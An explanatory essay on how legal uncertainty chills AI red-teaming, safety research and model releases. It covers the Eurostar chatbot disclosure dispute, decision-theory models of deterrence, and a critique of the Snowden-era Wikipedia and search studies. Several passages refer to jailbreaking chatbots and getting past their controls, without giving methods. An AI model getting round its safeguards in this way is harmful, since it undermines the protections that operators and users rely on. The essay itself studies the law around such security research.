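# How much legal uncertainty deters AI development and safety research, and how to estimate it

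## What a chilling effect is and which laws can cause one in AI work

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal consequences. The idea comes from American free-speech law, where judges worried that vague or overbroad statutes would silence people the state had no right to punish. It also applies to conduct, which in artificial intelligence (AI) includes testing other companies' systems for flaws, studying the risks those systems pose, publishing the findings and releasing models to the public. It is hard to measure how much of this work unclear law discourages, because that requires estimating how much work was never done.

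A 2025 dispute illustrates the problem. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found several flaws in the rail operator Eurostar's customer chatbot during routine testing that Eurostar had not commissioned, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that the firm alerted Eurostar on 11 June, heard nothing, and reached its head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. The testers say Eurostar at one point accused them of blackmail, although they had reported the flaws under its published disclosure policy. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. It says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts and no data was at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*.

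A tester doing a job like that might get past the chatbot's controls and want to know whether the weakness also exposes customer records. If it doesn't, one more prompt probably breaks only the website's terms, but if it does, the same prompt may be unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime in both Britain and the United States. She cannot find out which without sending the prompt, so she may well stop there and report only the weakness she has found.

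She faces legal uncertainty, meaning she doesn't know in advance whether a law covers an act or how anyone will enforce it. The law is clear in two neighbouring cases. Flooding Eurostar's live chatbot with traffic until it fails is plainly a crime. When the ban stops people from doing it, the result is intended deterrence, the drop in harmful activity that a law is supposed to produce. A tester with the owner's written permission for the whole job, on the other hand, has little to fear from anti-hacking law. If she gives up anyway, the cause is probably money, time or boredom. The chilling effect arises between these cases, where the law is unclear and testers drop a lawful next step out of fear.

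A fall in activity therefore does not prove a chilling effect. Suppose that published jailbreaks of some chatbot (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) halve in the year after its maker sues a tester. Some of the missing jailbreaks would have come from fraudsters, and the maker may have fixed the easy flaws. Some testers will have moved their work to a rival's model. A clear but foolish ban can also wipe out useful work, but the ban itself causes that loss, and clarifying the law would not bring the work back. A chilling effect also concerns only lawful acts, and where no court has ruled, nobody can say for certain whether the abandoned act was legal. Anyone estimating the effect therefore has to choose a reading of the law and state it.

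### From free-speech law to a theory of behaviour

*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the first use of the term to a 1951 article by the legal scholar Paul Freund. The US Supreme Court then developed the idea in cases about laws aimed at suspected communists. Its best-known statement came in a libel case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama law in effect required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or risk almost unlimited damages. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people would hold back even true criticism, because they might be unable to prove it in court or to afford the attempt. He wrote that they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". The Court therefore protected some false statements so that people would not be deterred from making true ones.

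Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this worry into a theory by treating the chilling effect as a problem in decision theory. In his account, a person may be quite sure that a rule does not cover what she plans to do, but courts make mistakes and might punish her anyway. Defending herself costs money even if she wins, and a vague rule makes her less sure what it covers. A rational person weighs these risks and costs against what the act is worth to her, and sometimes abstains. Schauer called this chilling of protected activity "invidious" and separated it from the "benign" deterrence of conduct that the law may properly prevent. This is the distinction drawn above between a chilling effect and intended deterrence.

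Penney disputes this account because psychological experiments suggest that people often do not weigh costs and benefits in this way, and many do not know what the law is. He cites a review of research on criminal deterrence that put its effects at "modest to negligible". In his own theory, people who are unsure of their position conform to what they take to be the social norm, and the effect grows as the threat becomes more personal. By 2022 a growing body of studies had found chilling effects, and he regarded the open questions as why they happen and how large they are. If he is right, a letter from a company's lawyers should change a researcher's behaviour more than the wording of a statute does. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, observe that universities and other employers often prefer caution even where an activity is common,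 probably legal and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. A researcher may therefore give up a project because of her employer's caution, without assessing the risk herself.

Sceptics reply that courts and commentators assume the chilling effect far more often than they demonstrate it. In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, Kendrick (2013) uses the example of rules that make liability for speech depend on the speaker's state of mind, such as the standard of fault in libel cases. The usual defence of these rules is that stricter liability would chill valuable speech. Kendrick accepts that chilling is probably real, but she objects that every claim about it predicts what speakers would have done under a different law, and that every proposed remedy needs a second such prediction. She calls the evidence "flimsy" and argues that it cannot support fine choices between legal rules.

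According to *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, the Supreme Court has never set a test for when a claim of chill should succeed. In *Laird v. Tatum* it rejected claims from people who said that army surveillance had inhibited their speech, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) it rejected claims from lawyers and journalists who feared interception of their calls. Yet in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of major donors, which they already gave to the federal government. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had required no proof of any actual burden. *Chill* describes this inconsistency even though it argues that courts should accept such claims more readily. Whether a claim succeeds in court is therefore not good evidence of how large the chilling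 effect is.

### The AI work at stake

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. AI companies do this to their own models, and outsiders do it too. Independent safety research is the study of a system's risks by people whom its developer neither employs nor directs. Much of it requires access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, which makes the researcher subject to the developer's terms and potentially to anti-hacking law. Good-faith research, a term that recurs in policies and exemptions, is testing done to find and report flaws, with care to avoid harm.

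An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Park and Albert note that research that touches only your own devices does not generally violate the main US anti-hacking statute, so testing such a model on your own machine raises few questions of unauthorised access. The legal risk falls more heavily on whoever releases the model, who cannot recall it afterwards. Park and Albert's discussion of published software offers a rough analogy. They consider prosecution unlikely for a tool with many realistic uses, but more likely the more specifically its maker intended it for crime. It is unclear whether courts would treat model weights the same way.

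### Sources of legal risk

Private parties bring civil cases, in which a court can order the loser to pay money or to stop doing something. Only governments bring criminal cases, which can end in a fine, prison and a criminal record. A single test can expose someone to both.

Terms of service are the contract between a company and its users. Park and Albert think courts are less likely to enforce such take-it-or-leave-it agreements than a negotiated non-disclosure agreement, but a user who has created an account will find it harder to argue that the terms do not apply. Companies rarely sue over a breach because the damages would be small, but one may occasionally sue at a loss to discourage others from breaching the terms.

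The main laws against unauthorised access to computers are the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the UK Computer Misuse Act. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren*, using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose generally does not violate the CFAA, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors to leave good-faith security research alone. That guidance does not bind courts, and some courts have found that a breach of terms combined with a cease-and-desist letter can show a lack of authorisation. It is also unclear how the CFAA applies to attacks on AI models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that many of these attacks need no unauthorised access, but a separate clause of the CFAA punishes unauthorised "damage", defined broadly enough to include impairing the integrity of a program or its data.

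Fraud law can expose researchers to prosecution even where anti-hacking law now would not. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that studies involving impersonation or deception may fall under the federal wire fraud statute, which brings back a criminal risk that many researchers believe has gone. The content of a test can also create legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that in some places it is illegal to knowingly prompt a model to produce certain material, whatever the purpose, and that a company's promise not to sue is no defence to a criminal charge.

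Anti-circumvention law, chiefly section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Most courts hold that a user who breaks a lock can be liable even if their later use of the work is legal under copyright law. The US Copyright Office reviews temporary exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research. The statute does not clearly cover a chatbot's content filter, because liability requires the lock to protect a copyrighted work.

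Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A researcher can face a defamation claim over a factual error in a harsh report, and a developer can face one over what its model writes. The activist Robby Starbuck, for example, is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. US law requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines how Starbuck might prove this.

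Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm from a defective product, and negligence covers harm caused by carelessness. It is disputed how far either applies to a chatbot's output. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) urges American courts to hold the companies responsible. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University and wants a new statute with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

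Release rules govern who may receive an AI model and on what conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just launched, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government placed export controls on them. Techdirt traced the controls to a jailbreak that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported to officials. A developer planning a launch that spring could hardly have predicted this outcome from the statutes.

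| Source of risk | Who can enforce it in the US | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The company providing the service | Account closure, blocked access, usually small damages |
| Anti-hacking law | Prosecutors; anyone harmed who can plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm | Fines and prison; damages and orders to stop |
| Fraud law | Federal and state prosecutors | Fines and prison |
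| Anti-circumvention law | Injured parties such as copyright owners; prosecutors, if the act was wilful and for gain | Damages and orders to stop; fines and prison |
| Defamation | The person or company the statement is about | Damages |
| Product liability and negligence | Injured people and their families | Damages |
| Release rules | Government agencies | Limits on who may receive a model, and penalties for ignoring them |

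### The steps of an estimate

"Legal uncertainty deters AI research" is too loose a claim to test. Five steps turn it into something that evidence can support or undermine.

1. Name the rule and the conduct. "The CFAA's damage clause and uncommissioned red-teaming of live chatbots" will do; "regulation and innovation" will not. The conduct should include only acts that are lawful on the chosen reading of the law, or intended deterrence will creep into the total.
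2. Choose a measure. Kendrick sorts the existing evidence into litigation records, quantitative comparisons, interviews and surveys, and economic models. Surveys can ask about motive but depend on what people admit. Behavioural counts, such as Penney's study of Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 surveillance revelations, record what people did and leave the reason to inference.
3. Find a comparison case, an estimate of what would have happened without the law or event. An interrupted time series fits the trend before the event and looks for a jump or a change of slope after it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event did not touch.
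4. Transfer the result to AI. This takes two fractions. The exposed share is the part of the activity that the unclear rule could plausibly reach, and the response share is the part of that exposed activity which people drop, delay or move because of the rule. The affected amount is the baseline level of activity multiplied by both.
5. State the range. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers would otherwise run 1,000 projects a year, that the rule could reach 40% of them, and that the response share lies somewhere between 5% and 25%. The rule then affects between 20 and 100 projects a year. Some of those will only be late, or will have moved to another model, so the number lost outright is smaller.

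## How unclear law changes a decision

Schauer's idea that a rational person weighs legal risk against the value of an act can be written as a simple rule. She goes ahead if

B − C > p × L

Here B is the project's value to her, C is the time and money it takes, p is the chance she sees of legal trouble, and L is the loss that trouble would cause her. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner reasoned this way in 1974. In a passage Penney quotes, they wrote that a vague criminal statute that might cover the expression of ideas burdens that expression with "an expected punishment cost".

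For a lawful project, p covers only false accusations, failed lawsuits and court errors. It is also her own estimate, which can be far from how often people actually get into legal trouble.

### The rule in figures

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 projects a year are worth between $0 and $20,000 each to their authors after all costs except legal risk, spread evenly over that range. Every author believes there is a 2% chance of a dispute that would cost $150,000, so the expected cost is $3,000. Authors drop every project worth less than that, which is 150 projects, or 15%. If fear makes authors give the risk twice its weight, they act as if the expected cost were $6,000 and drop 300 projects, or 30%.

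The projects that disappear are the ones worth least to their authors. The first 150 are worth $1,500 each on average, so their authors lose $225,000 out of a total of $10 million, or about 2%. Doubling the fear doubles the number of lost projects to 300 but quadruples the authors' loss to $900,000, or 9%. Estimates of the same effect can therefore differ widely depending on whether they measure the number of lost projects or their value.

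The share of projects dropped also depends on how their values are spread. Students whose projects are spread evenly in value between $0 and $5,000 would drop 60% of them at the same expected cost, while a firm that clears at least $30,000 on every job would drop none. A response share measured in one group is therefore a poor guide to another group's response unless we know how many projects in each group are worth close to the expected cost.

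The figures can also be used to check p. If p is 2%, the 850 projects that go ahead should produce about 17 disputes a year. Finding only two would suggest that researchers overrate the risk or that most disputes end in unpublished letters. Surveys can measure how much researchers fear legal action, but judging whether that fear is proportionate requires a count of disputes. If the fear is excessive, better information would bring back some projects without any change in the law.

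### Why the public can lose more than the researcher

The formula includes only what a project is worth to the person who decides. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an uncommissioned test of a chatbot is worth $2,000 to the tester, mostly in reputation, and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw whose repair would save the company's customers $500,000. The tester faces the same $3,000 expected cost, so she drops the test, and the public loses an expected $50,000. If all 150 lost projects were like this one, the public would lose an expected $7.5 million, while the testers would lose at most $300,000.

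That figure is an upper estimate. Another tester may find the same flaw a month later, in which case customers lose only a month of protection. The company may also ignore the report, and publishing some flaws helps criminals before it helps anyone else.

Developers who release open-weight models are in a similar position to the tester, because most of a free model's value goes to the people who download it. A company that sells access to its own model collects much more of that value, so it can justify taking more legal risk. The same unclear rule will therefore tend to discourage free releases and outside testing more than commercial services.

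### Too much care or too little

A developer decides both whether to proceed and how carefully. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, challenged the usual assumption that people know exactly how much care the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, formalized the argument in a model where uncertainty can lead to too much or too little care.

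Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of risk the railway takes, B(x) its profit, and H(x) the expected harm to the neighbours. Profit and harm both rise with x. The best level for society, s, is where a little more risk adds as much to profit as to harm. If the law clearly sets the limit at s and makes violators pay for all the harm they cause, the railway does best by choosing s.

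Now suppose that the railway does not know where a court will set the limit. It knows only F(x), the chance that the court will find a given level of risk too high. Its expected gain is B(x) − F(x) × H(x). The formula for its incentive to go slightly beyond s is

(1 − F(s)) × H′(s) − F′(s) × H(s)

where the dash marks how fast a quantity rises as x rises. The first term is the part of the extra harm that the railway expects not to pay for, because the court may let it off. This encourages too little care. The second term comes from the fact that every step towards caution lowers the chance of having to pay anything, which encourages too much care. When the second term is larger, the railway is more careful than the law requires.

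The same thing can happen to an AI developer. In this invented example, a developer can spend $0, $100,000 or $200,000 on testing a model before launch. The law is meant to require $100,000, and a developer found at fault in court pays $1 million. The table shows testing costs plus expected payments under a clear law and under two kinds of uncertainty.

| Spending on testing | Clear law | Unclear law, where testing helps a lot | Unclear law, where testing helps little |
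|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | 90% chance of fault: $900,000 | 60% chance of fault: $600,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 30% chance of fault: $400,000 | 55% chance of fault: $650,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 5% chance of fault: $250,000 | 50% chance of fault: $700,000 |

If testing helps a lot, the second $100,000 of testing cuts expected payments by $250,000, so the developer spends $200,000, twice the amount the law was meant to produce. If testing helps only a little, each $100,000 cuts expected payments by just $50,000, so the developer does no testing.

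If the launch is worth $500,000, a developer in the last column abandons it, because even the cheapest option costs $600,000. Under the clear law, it would have spent $100,000 on proper testing, launched lawfully and come out $400,000 ahead, so the uncertainty has a chilling effect. If the launch were worth $800,000, the developer would go ahead without testing, and the uncertainty would have defeated the deterrence the law intended. Even in the column where developers test more, they abandon some projects, because a launch has to be worth more than $250,000 instead of $100,000. Suppliers can face a similar choice about products that earn them little, so lawsuits over medical implants are useful evidence.

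Raising the penalty does not fix this. If the penalty for fault were $3 million, the totals in the last column would be $1.8 million, $1.75 million and $1.7 million. A developer that launched would then do the most testing, but only a launch worth more than $1.7 million would go ahead. Calfee and Craswell find more generally that larger penalties make excessive care more likely. They also reject the common advice to raise penalties in proportion to the number of offenders who escape, because under some legal rules penalties should be lowered instead. Errors do not cancel out even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. But if violators pay only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, the second term of the formula disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care.

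Calfee and Craswell assume that people maximise profit and do not mind risk, and they do not consider how much of an activity people undertake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, consider how uncertainty harms a firm when regulators concentrate on the worst violations. A firm gains nothing by complying with a wide margin, but it loses more the further over the line a court or regulator finds it. Greater uncertainty makes findings far to either side of the line more likely, so the firm is worse off on average even if it changes nothing. This is why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A company that asks for clarity may therefore be harmed by uncertainty without being close to abandoning a project.

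### What the formula leaves out

Waiting can be worth more than acting even when a project has a positive expected value. Suppose a release is worth $100,000 to a developer, and a court will decide within a year whether a liability statute covers it. There is a 30% chance that it does, and anyone who has already released would then owe $200,000. Releasing now is worth $40,000 on average. Releasing only after a favourable ruling, when the release would be worth $90,000, is worth $63,000 on average, so the developer waits. If no ruling were expected, waiting would gain it nothing and it would release at once. But if every developer waits for another to become the test case, the court never gets to rule.

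Winners rarely recover their legal fees in the United States, because each side usually pays its own lawyers. Suppose that $100,000 of the $150,000 dispute in the first example is legal fees. A precedent that made the tester certain to win, but did not make companies less likely to sue, would lower her expected cost only from $3,000 to $2,000, and authors would still drop 10% of projects.

The formula also helps explain why employers are so cautious. A university lawyer who approves a risky project gets little credit if it succeeds and much of the blame if a company complains. This lawyer's B is close to zero, so even a small p is enough for a refusal, however valuable the research. However, the employer may also pay for a researcher's defence, which lets her take on some projects she would never attempt alone.

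Limited assets have the opposite effect. A start-up with $300,000 cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a standard topic in works such as *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2003). If a finding of fault costs the developer in the table $300,000 instead of $1 million, its cheapest choice where testing helps a lot is to spend $100,000 on testing, for a total expected cost of $190,000. Where testing helps little, it does no testing, expects to pay $180,000 and goes ahead with the $500,000 launch that a richer company would abandon. Limited assets do not protect a defendant from prison, however, and an individual who would lose her savings may fear the loss far more than its expected value suggests.

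### Social pressure

Penney argues that uncertain people follow social norms instead of weighing consequences, drawing on an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved, when it had not moved at all. They gave varied answers when alone but converged on a shared answer when they spoke aloud in groups of three, and they kept to that answer when Sherif later tested them alone. Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel similarly found that participants relied more on social norms when a legal rule was more ambiguous.

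Obeying the law is a strong norm, so someone who doubts whether an act is legal will usually avoid it. But a norm can also encourage a legally doubtful act. In a group of security testers who all probe systems without permission, a newcomer might respond to the same doubt by doing what the others do.

Penney supports his claim about personal threats with a 2017 study in which participants responded to scenarios involving a statute, surveillance and a personal legal threat. The statute had the weakest effect and the personal threat the strongest. He then fitted a quadratic curve to the answers and proposed using it to predict the size of chilling effects elsewhere. That goes too far, because the curve relates the responses to only three levels of "personalisation", and a quadratic curve can pass through any three averages. The ordering is more useful, although the basic rule would also explain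 part of it. Someone who receives a lawyer's letter learns that a person able to sue has noticed her, which raises p.

Penney's later book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power and authority of whoever poses the threat. Chen's *Book review* (2026) reports that Penney again ranks personal threats as the strongest. Interviewed by Hendrix in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney described deterrence theory as weakened but "not fully discredited", and argued that people sometimes hold back without being aware of it. If so, surveys will miss part of the effect, because people cannot report motives they have not noticed.

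The theory implies that people shift towards conventional behaviour as well as falling silent. A researcher who gives up uncommissioned attacks on live chatbots may run a standard benchmark instead, and a count of published papers would show no loss. The theory may apply less well to AI companies, because much of the research behind Penney's criticism of deterrence concerns people who do not know the law, whereas a large developer has a legal department to explain it. The expected-cost rule probably describes such a company better than it describes a lone tester.

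### What to look for in the evidence

These mechanisms can operate together, but each would leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What the evidence should show if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Projects worth least to their authors go first, and losses grow with the likely penalty |
| Too much care | Spending on testing rises above what the law requires, and some marginal projects disappear |
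| Too little care | Testing stays flat or falls where it does little to protect a developer in court |
| Waiting | Activity drops before an expected ruling and recovers if the ruling is favourable |
| Legal fees | People still hold back after courts have sided with researchers, unless lawsuits become rarer or cheaper |
| Employers' lawyers | Employees drop valuable and minor projects alike, while independent researchers with similar legal exposure continue |
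| Limited assets | Richer firms withdraw from a risky activity while poorer ones stay, except where the penalty is criminal |
| Social pressure | Unusual projects go first, whatever they are worth, and communities with the same legal exposure respond differently |

The kinds of projects people abandon are better evidence of what deterred them than the number of projects they abandon. Suppose a company threatens to sue a tester, and other testers then give up their least rewarding work on its models. That fits the expected-cost rule. If they instead keep the routine, poorly paid work and drop an unconventional project that would have established their reputations, social pressure is the likelier cause, and lowering the penalty would probably bring back little of the lost work.

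## How Wikipedia and search traffic changed after the 2013 surveillance revelations

One way to measure a chilling effect is to compare what people did before and after an event that should have frightened them. The best-known example began on 6 June 2013, when newspapers started to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Reading about terrorism remained lawful after the leak, so any drop in it caused by fear would be a chilling effect.

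The researcher first lists the activities that the event should make people avoid, ideally before looking at any traffic. She also picks similar activities that it should not affect. She then fits an interrupted time series to the sensitive activities. The usual formula is

Y = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × time since the event + error

Y is the month's activity, β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the monthly growth before the event. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so β2 is the sudden jump and β3 is the change in monthly growth. The comparison is the earlier trend, β0 + β1 × time, extended past the event. The estimate depends on the assumption that this trend would have continued without the event.

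### Penney's Wikipedia study

Penney used this method in a 2016 article, *Chilling Effects*, which shares its main title with his later book. He took 48 words from the terrorism category of a list of words that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, and matched them to English Wikipedia articles. They included "dirty bomb" and "jihad" but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". The list gave him a selection made by someone else, and he did not assume that Wikipedia readers knew about it.

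To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate them from 1 to 5. The average was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble if the government found out, and about 2 for how privacy-sensitive the topic was and how likely they were to delete their browser history. The average was higher, at 2.62, for how likely they were to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Penney took this as a sign that awareness of surveillance matters, though 2.62 is below the middle of the scale. Avoidance scores ranged from 2.07 for Nigeria to 3.46 for improvised explosive devices.

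The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney added them up by month, giving him 32 data points, 17 of them from before June 2013. In his first model, monthly views dropped suddenly by 995,085 in June 2013, and the slowly rising trend did not change significantly.

Two months of unusually high traffic to the Hamas article distorted that result. Israel fought Hamas in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014, and the article drew 928,533 and 1,220,490 views in those months, compared with an average of about 72,000 in other months. Penney reported the results with and without the article. Without it, the sudden loss shrank to 693,617 views, but the trend reversed from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. The case for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one article, which is defensible because a spike in the second-to-last month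 can easily make a trend over a short period slope upwards.

He then narrowed the study to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, leaving out one with an extreme month, and compared them with other groups.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Share of the May 2013 level | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism-related topics | −995,085 | −34% | Rising before and after |
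| The same without Hamas | −693,617 | −24% | Rise turned into a fall |
| 30 most sensitive | −225,867 | −26% | Rise turned into a fall |
| 23 on domestic security | −90,921 | −19% | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 | −2% | Falling before and after |
| 26 most popular | −1.7 million | −7% | No significant change |
| All English Wikipedia | −1.5 billion | −15% | Rising before and after |

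Press reports in April 2016 gave the fall in article views as either 20 percent or "nearly 30 percent". The smaller figure, used by Common Dreams (2016), compares average monthly views before June 2013 (2,775,709) with the average afterwards (2,249,095). Penney gives this fall as approximately 19.5%, although the two averages differ by 19.0%. The larger figure describes the sudden drop from the high level just before the leak, which The Standard, carrying a Reuters story, put at 3.0 million views a month, up from a low of about 2.2 million. In Penney's models, the sudden drop is over 30% with the Hamas article and just under 25% without it. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Surveillance Impacts Presentation* gives both kinds of figure, as "up to 25%" and "on average 19.5%".

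Neither press figure is adjusted for the 15% fall in all English Wikipedia traffic at the same time. Penney subtracts that fall, which leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points for the 47 articles and 11 for the 30 most sensitive. The estimated loss is far larger if the earlier trend is extended. On that trend, the 47 articles would have drawn about 3.6 million views in August 2014, but the fitted value for that month is below 2 million, a loss of nearly half the expected traffic. This estimate assumes that readership would otherwise have kept growing by 41,421 views every month.

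### Google searches in eleven countries

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) covers 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, week by week through 2013. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, from a group of young professionals who suggested 101 embarrassing topics, and from Google's list of the year's top searches. Almost 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers each rated one term for how much trouble searching for it might cause. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 for trouble with the US government, and "agriculture" scored 1.05.

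Their model allows each term, country and week to have its own normal level, and estimates whether searches for sensitive terms fell relative to the others after 6 June, an approach close to difference-in-differences. Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's search index, which averaged 13. The paper puts the fall at roughly 10%, although two points out of 13 is closer to 15%. The drop was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Outside the United States, people also made fewer searches that might get them in trouble with a friend.

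The 5% in press accounts comes from an earlier version. Tucker's summary, published by Wittes (2014) as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, put the US fall at around 5%, and Penney uses the same figure. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described that version as showing a "small but definite" change in the United States but not in other countries. A year later the estimate had doubled and covered all eleven countries, so anyone citing a figure from this study should say which version it came from.

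The data end in December 2013, so they cannot show an effect lasting more than about seven months, but the effect did not obviously fade in that time. For each extra point on the five-point scale of government trouble, US searches fell by 2.0 index points in the five weeks after the leak, compared with the five weeks before, and by 2.2 points over the whole year. Abroad, the corresponding falls were 0.9 and 1.1 points. Penney reports that Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of privacy tools around the same event, found changes that "faded quickly".

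Marthews and Tucker were too confident when they wrote, in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), that such studies let policymakers move on from asking whether a chilling effect exists to deciding what to do about it.

### Other explanations for the fall

News about terrorism was already fading in June 2013. Two brothers had bombed the Boston Marathon on 15 April, and views of the 47 Wikipedia articles Penney studied peaked that month. Some of the later decline may therefore have come from readers losing interest in the story. Marthews and Tucker controlled for news coverage, but they counted only stories that mentioned the NSA and Snowden, so their control would miss the fading news about terrorism. Their analysis of a ten-week window addresses this problem better, because the window starts in early May, after the bombing, and still shows a similar fall in the United States.

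Part of the Wikipedia result could also be seasonal. Many students use Wikipedia, and the site as a whole lost traffic in June 2013. Penney's data include only one earlier summer, and views of the articles he studied dipped then too. A straight line fitted to 17 months of data cannot separate a summer dip from a reaction to the news. Marthews and Tucker tested for a seasonal effect by pretending that the leak had happened in June 2012, and found no significant change in searches.

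Another problem is that Wikipedia's readers were moving from computers to phones. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newsletter, points out that Penney's article counts cover only desktop views. Penney describes his figures for all of English Wikipedia as covering all platforms. A steady move to phones would make the desktop figures fall while the total kept growing, and he attributes that contrast to surveillance. However, it would not explain a sudden drop in June, and his smaller comparison groups came from the same desktop data as the article counts.

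The estimated effect depends heavily on which of those groups is used for comparison. Traffic to the 30 most sensitive articles fell 26%, which is 24 points more than the fall for the infrastructure articles but only 7 points more than the fall for the domestic security articles. Penney writes that the security group's fall was not significant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. When he corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the security group's fall shrinks to 7% and is no longer significant, while the sensitive articles still fall 25%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the two groups from 7 points to 18.

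A good comparison group should also have been moving in the same direction before the revelations. The infrastructure articles were losing about 11,000 views a month while the sensitive ones were gaining 26,000, so it is unclear whether the two groups would have moved in the same direction without them.

Both studies also chose their comparison items with hindsight. Penney's popular articles were the ten most viewed in each of 2012, 2013 and 2014, so some made the list because of events after the leak. Google's top searches for 2013 have the same flaw. They include James Gandolfini, who died on 19 June, and the film *Man of Steel*, which came out on 14 June. Searches for such terms rose after 6 June for reasons unrelated to surveillance, and raters thought the terms harmless, so including them exaggerates the relative decline in sensitive searches. The test on 2012 data cannot reveal this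 problem, because in 2012 few people were searching for the stories of 2013.

### The dispute in court

The most detailed re-analysis came out of a lawsuit against the NSA over its surveillance, brought by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Penney (2018) restated his findings in support of the suit in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. The US Justice Department then paid a statistical consultant, Alan Salzberg, $560 an hour to review them. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) called the method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased".

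Some of his objections are weaker than others. He found that only two of the 48 articles had their busiest month in May 2013, while 35 peaked earlier and 11 peaked after the leak. But monthly views are so erratic that a real drop in June need not follow a peak in May. He also objected that half of the monthly totals lie outside the model's 95% confidence interval, when about 95% of them should lie inside. That is a mistake if the interval is for the trend line, as it appears to be, because such an interval shows uncertainty about the average, not about single months.

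His stronger objection is that Penney assumed the date of the change. A model that allows a single bend, in June 2013, will tend to show one there for any series that rises and later falls. A simple check is to rerun the model with each of the other months as the assumed date and see whether June 2013 stands out.

Salzberg also objected to adding up such different articles, because the busiest ones dominate the total. The four most viewed were Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan. Raters thought all four carried little risk, and none is among the 30 most sensitive. By subtraction, the 17 articles outside those 30 account for about 468,000 of the 694,000 views lost in June. Their views fell by roughly 23%, almost as much as the 26% for the sensitive articles. If fear of the government caused the drop, articles about bombs should have lost a much larger share of their views than articles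 about countries.

Salzberg extended the data to November 2018, with a gap from September 2014 to June 2015, and found no long-term decline from pre-June 2013 levels. This is evidence against a permanent effect but not against a temporary one. If his later figures include phone readers, as Wikimedia's data from 2015 onwards can, they might not show a continuing fall among desktop readers.

In *Second Penney Declaration*, Penney (2019) called the re-analysis flawed, answered six methodological criticisms and reported additional results. Salzberg (2019) responded later that month in *Second Salzberg Declaration*. Each was writing for one side of a lawsuit, so neither is neutral.

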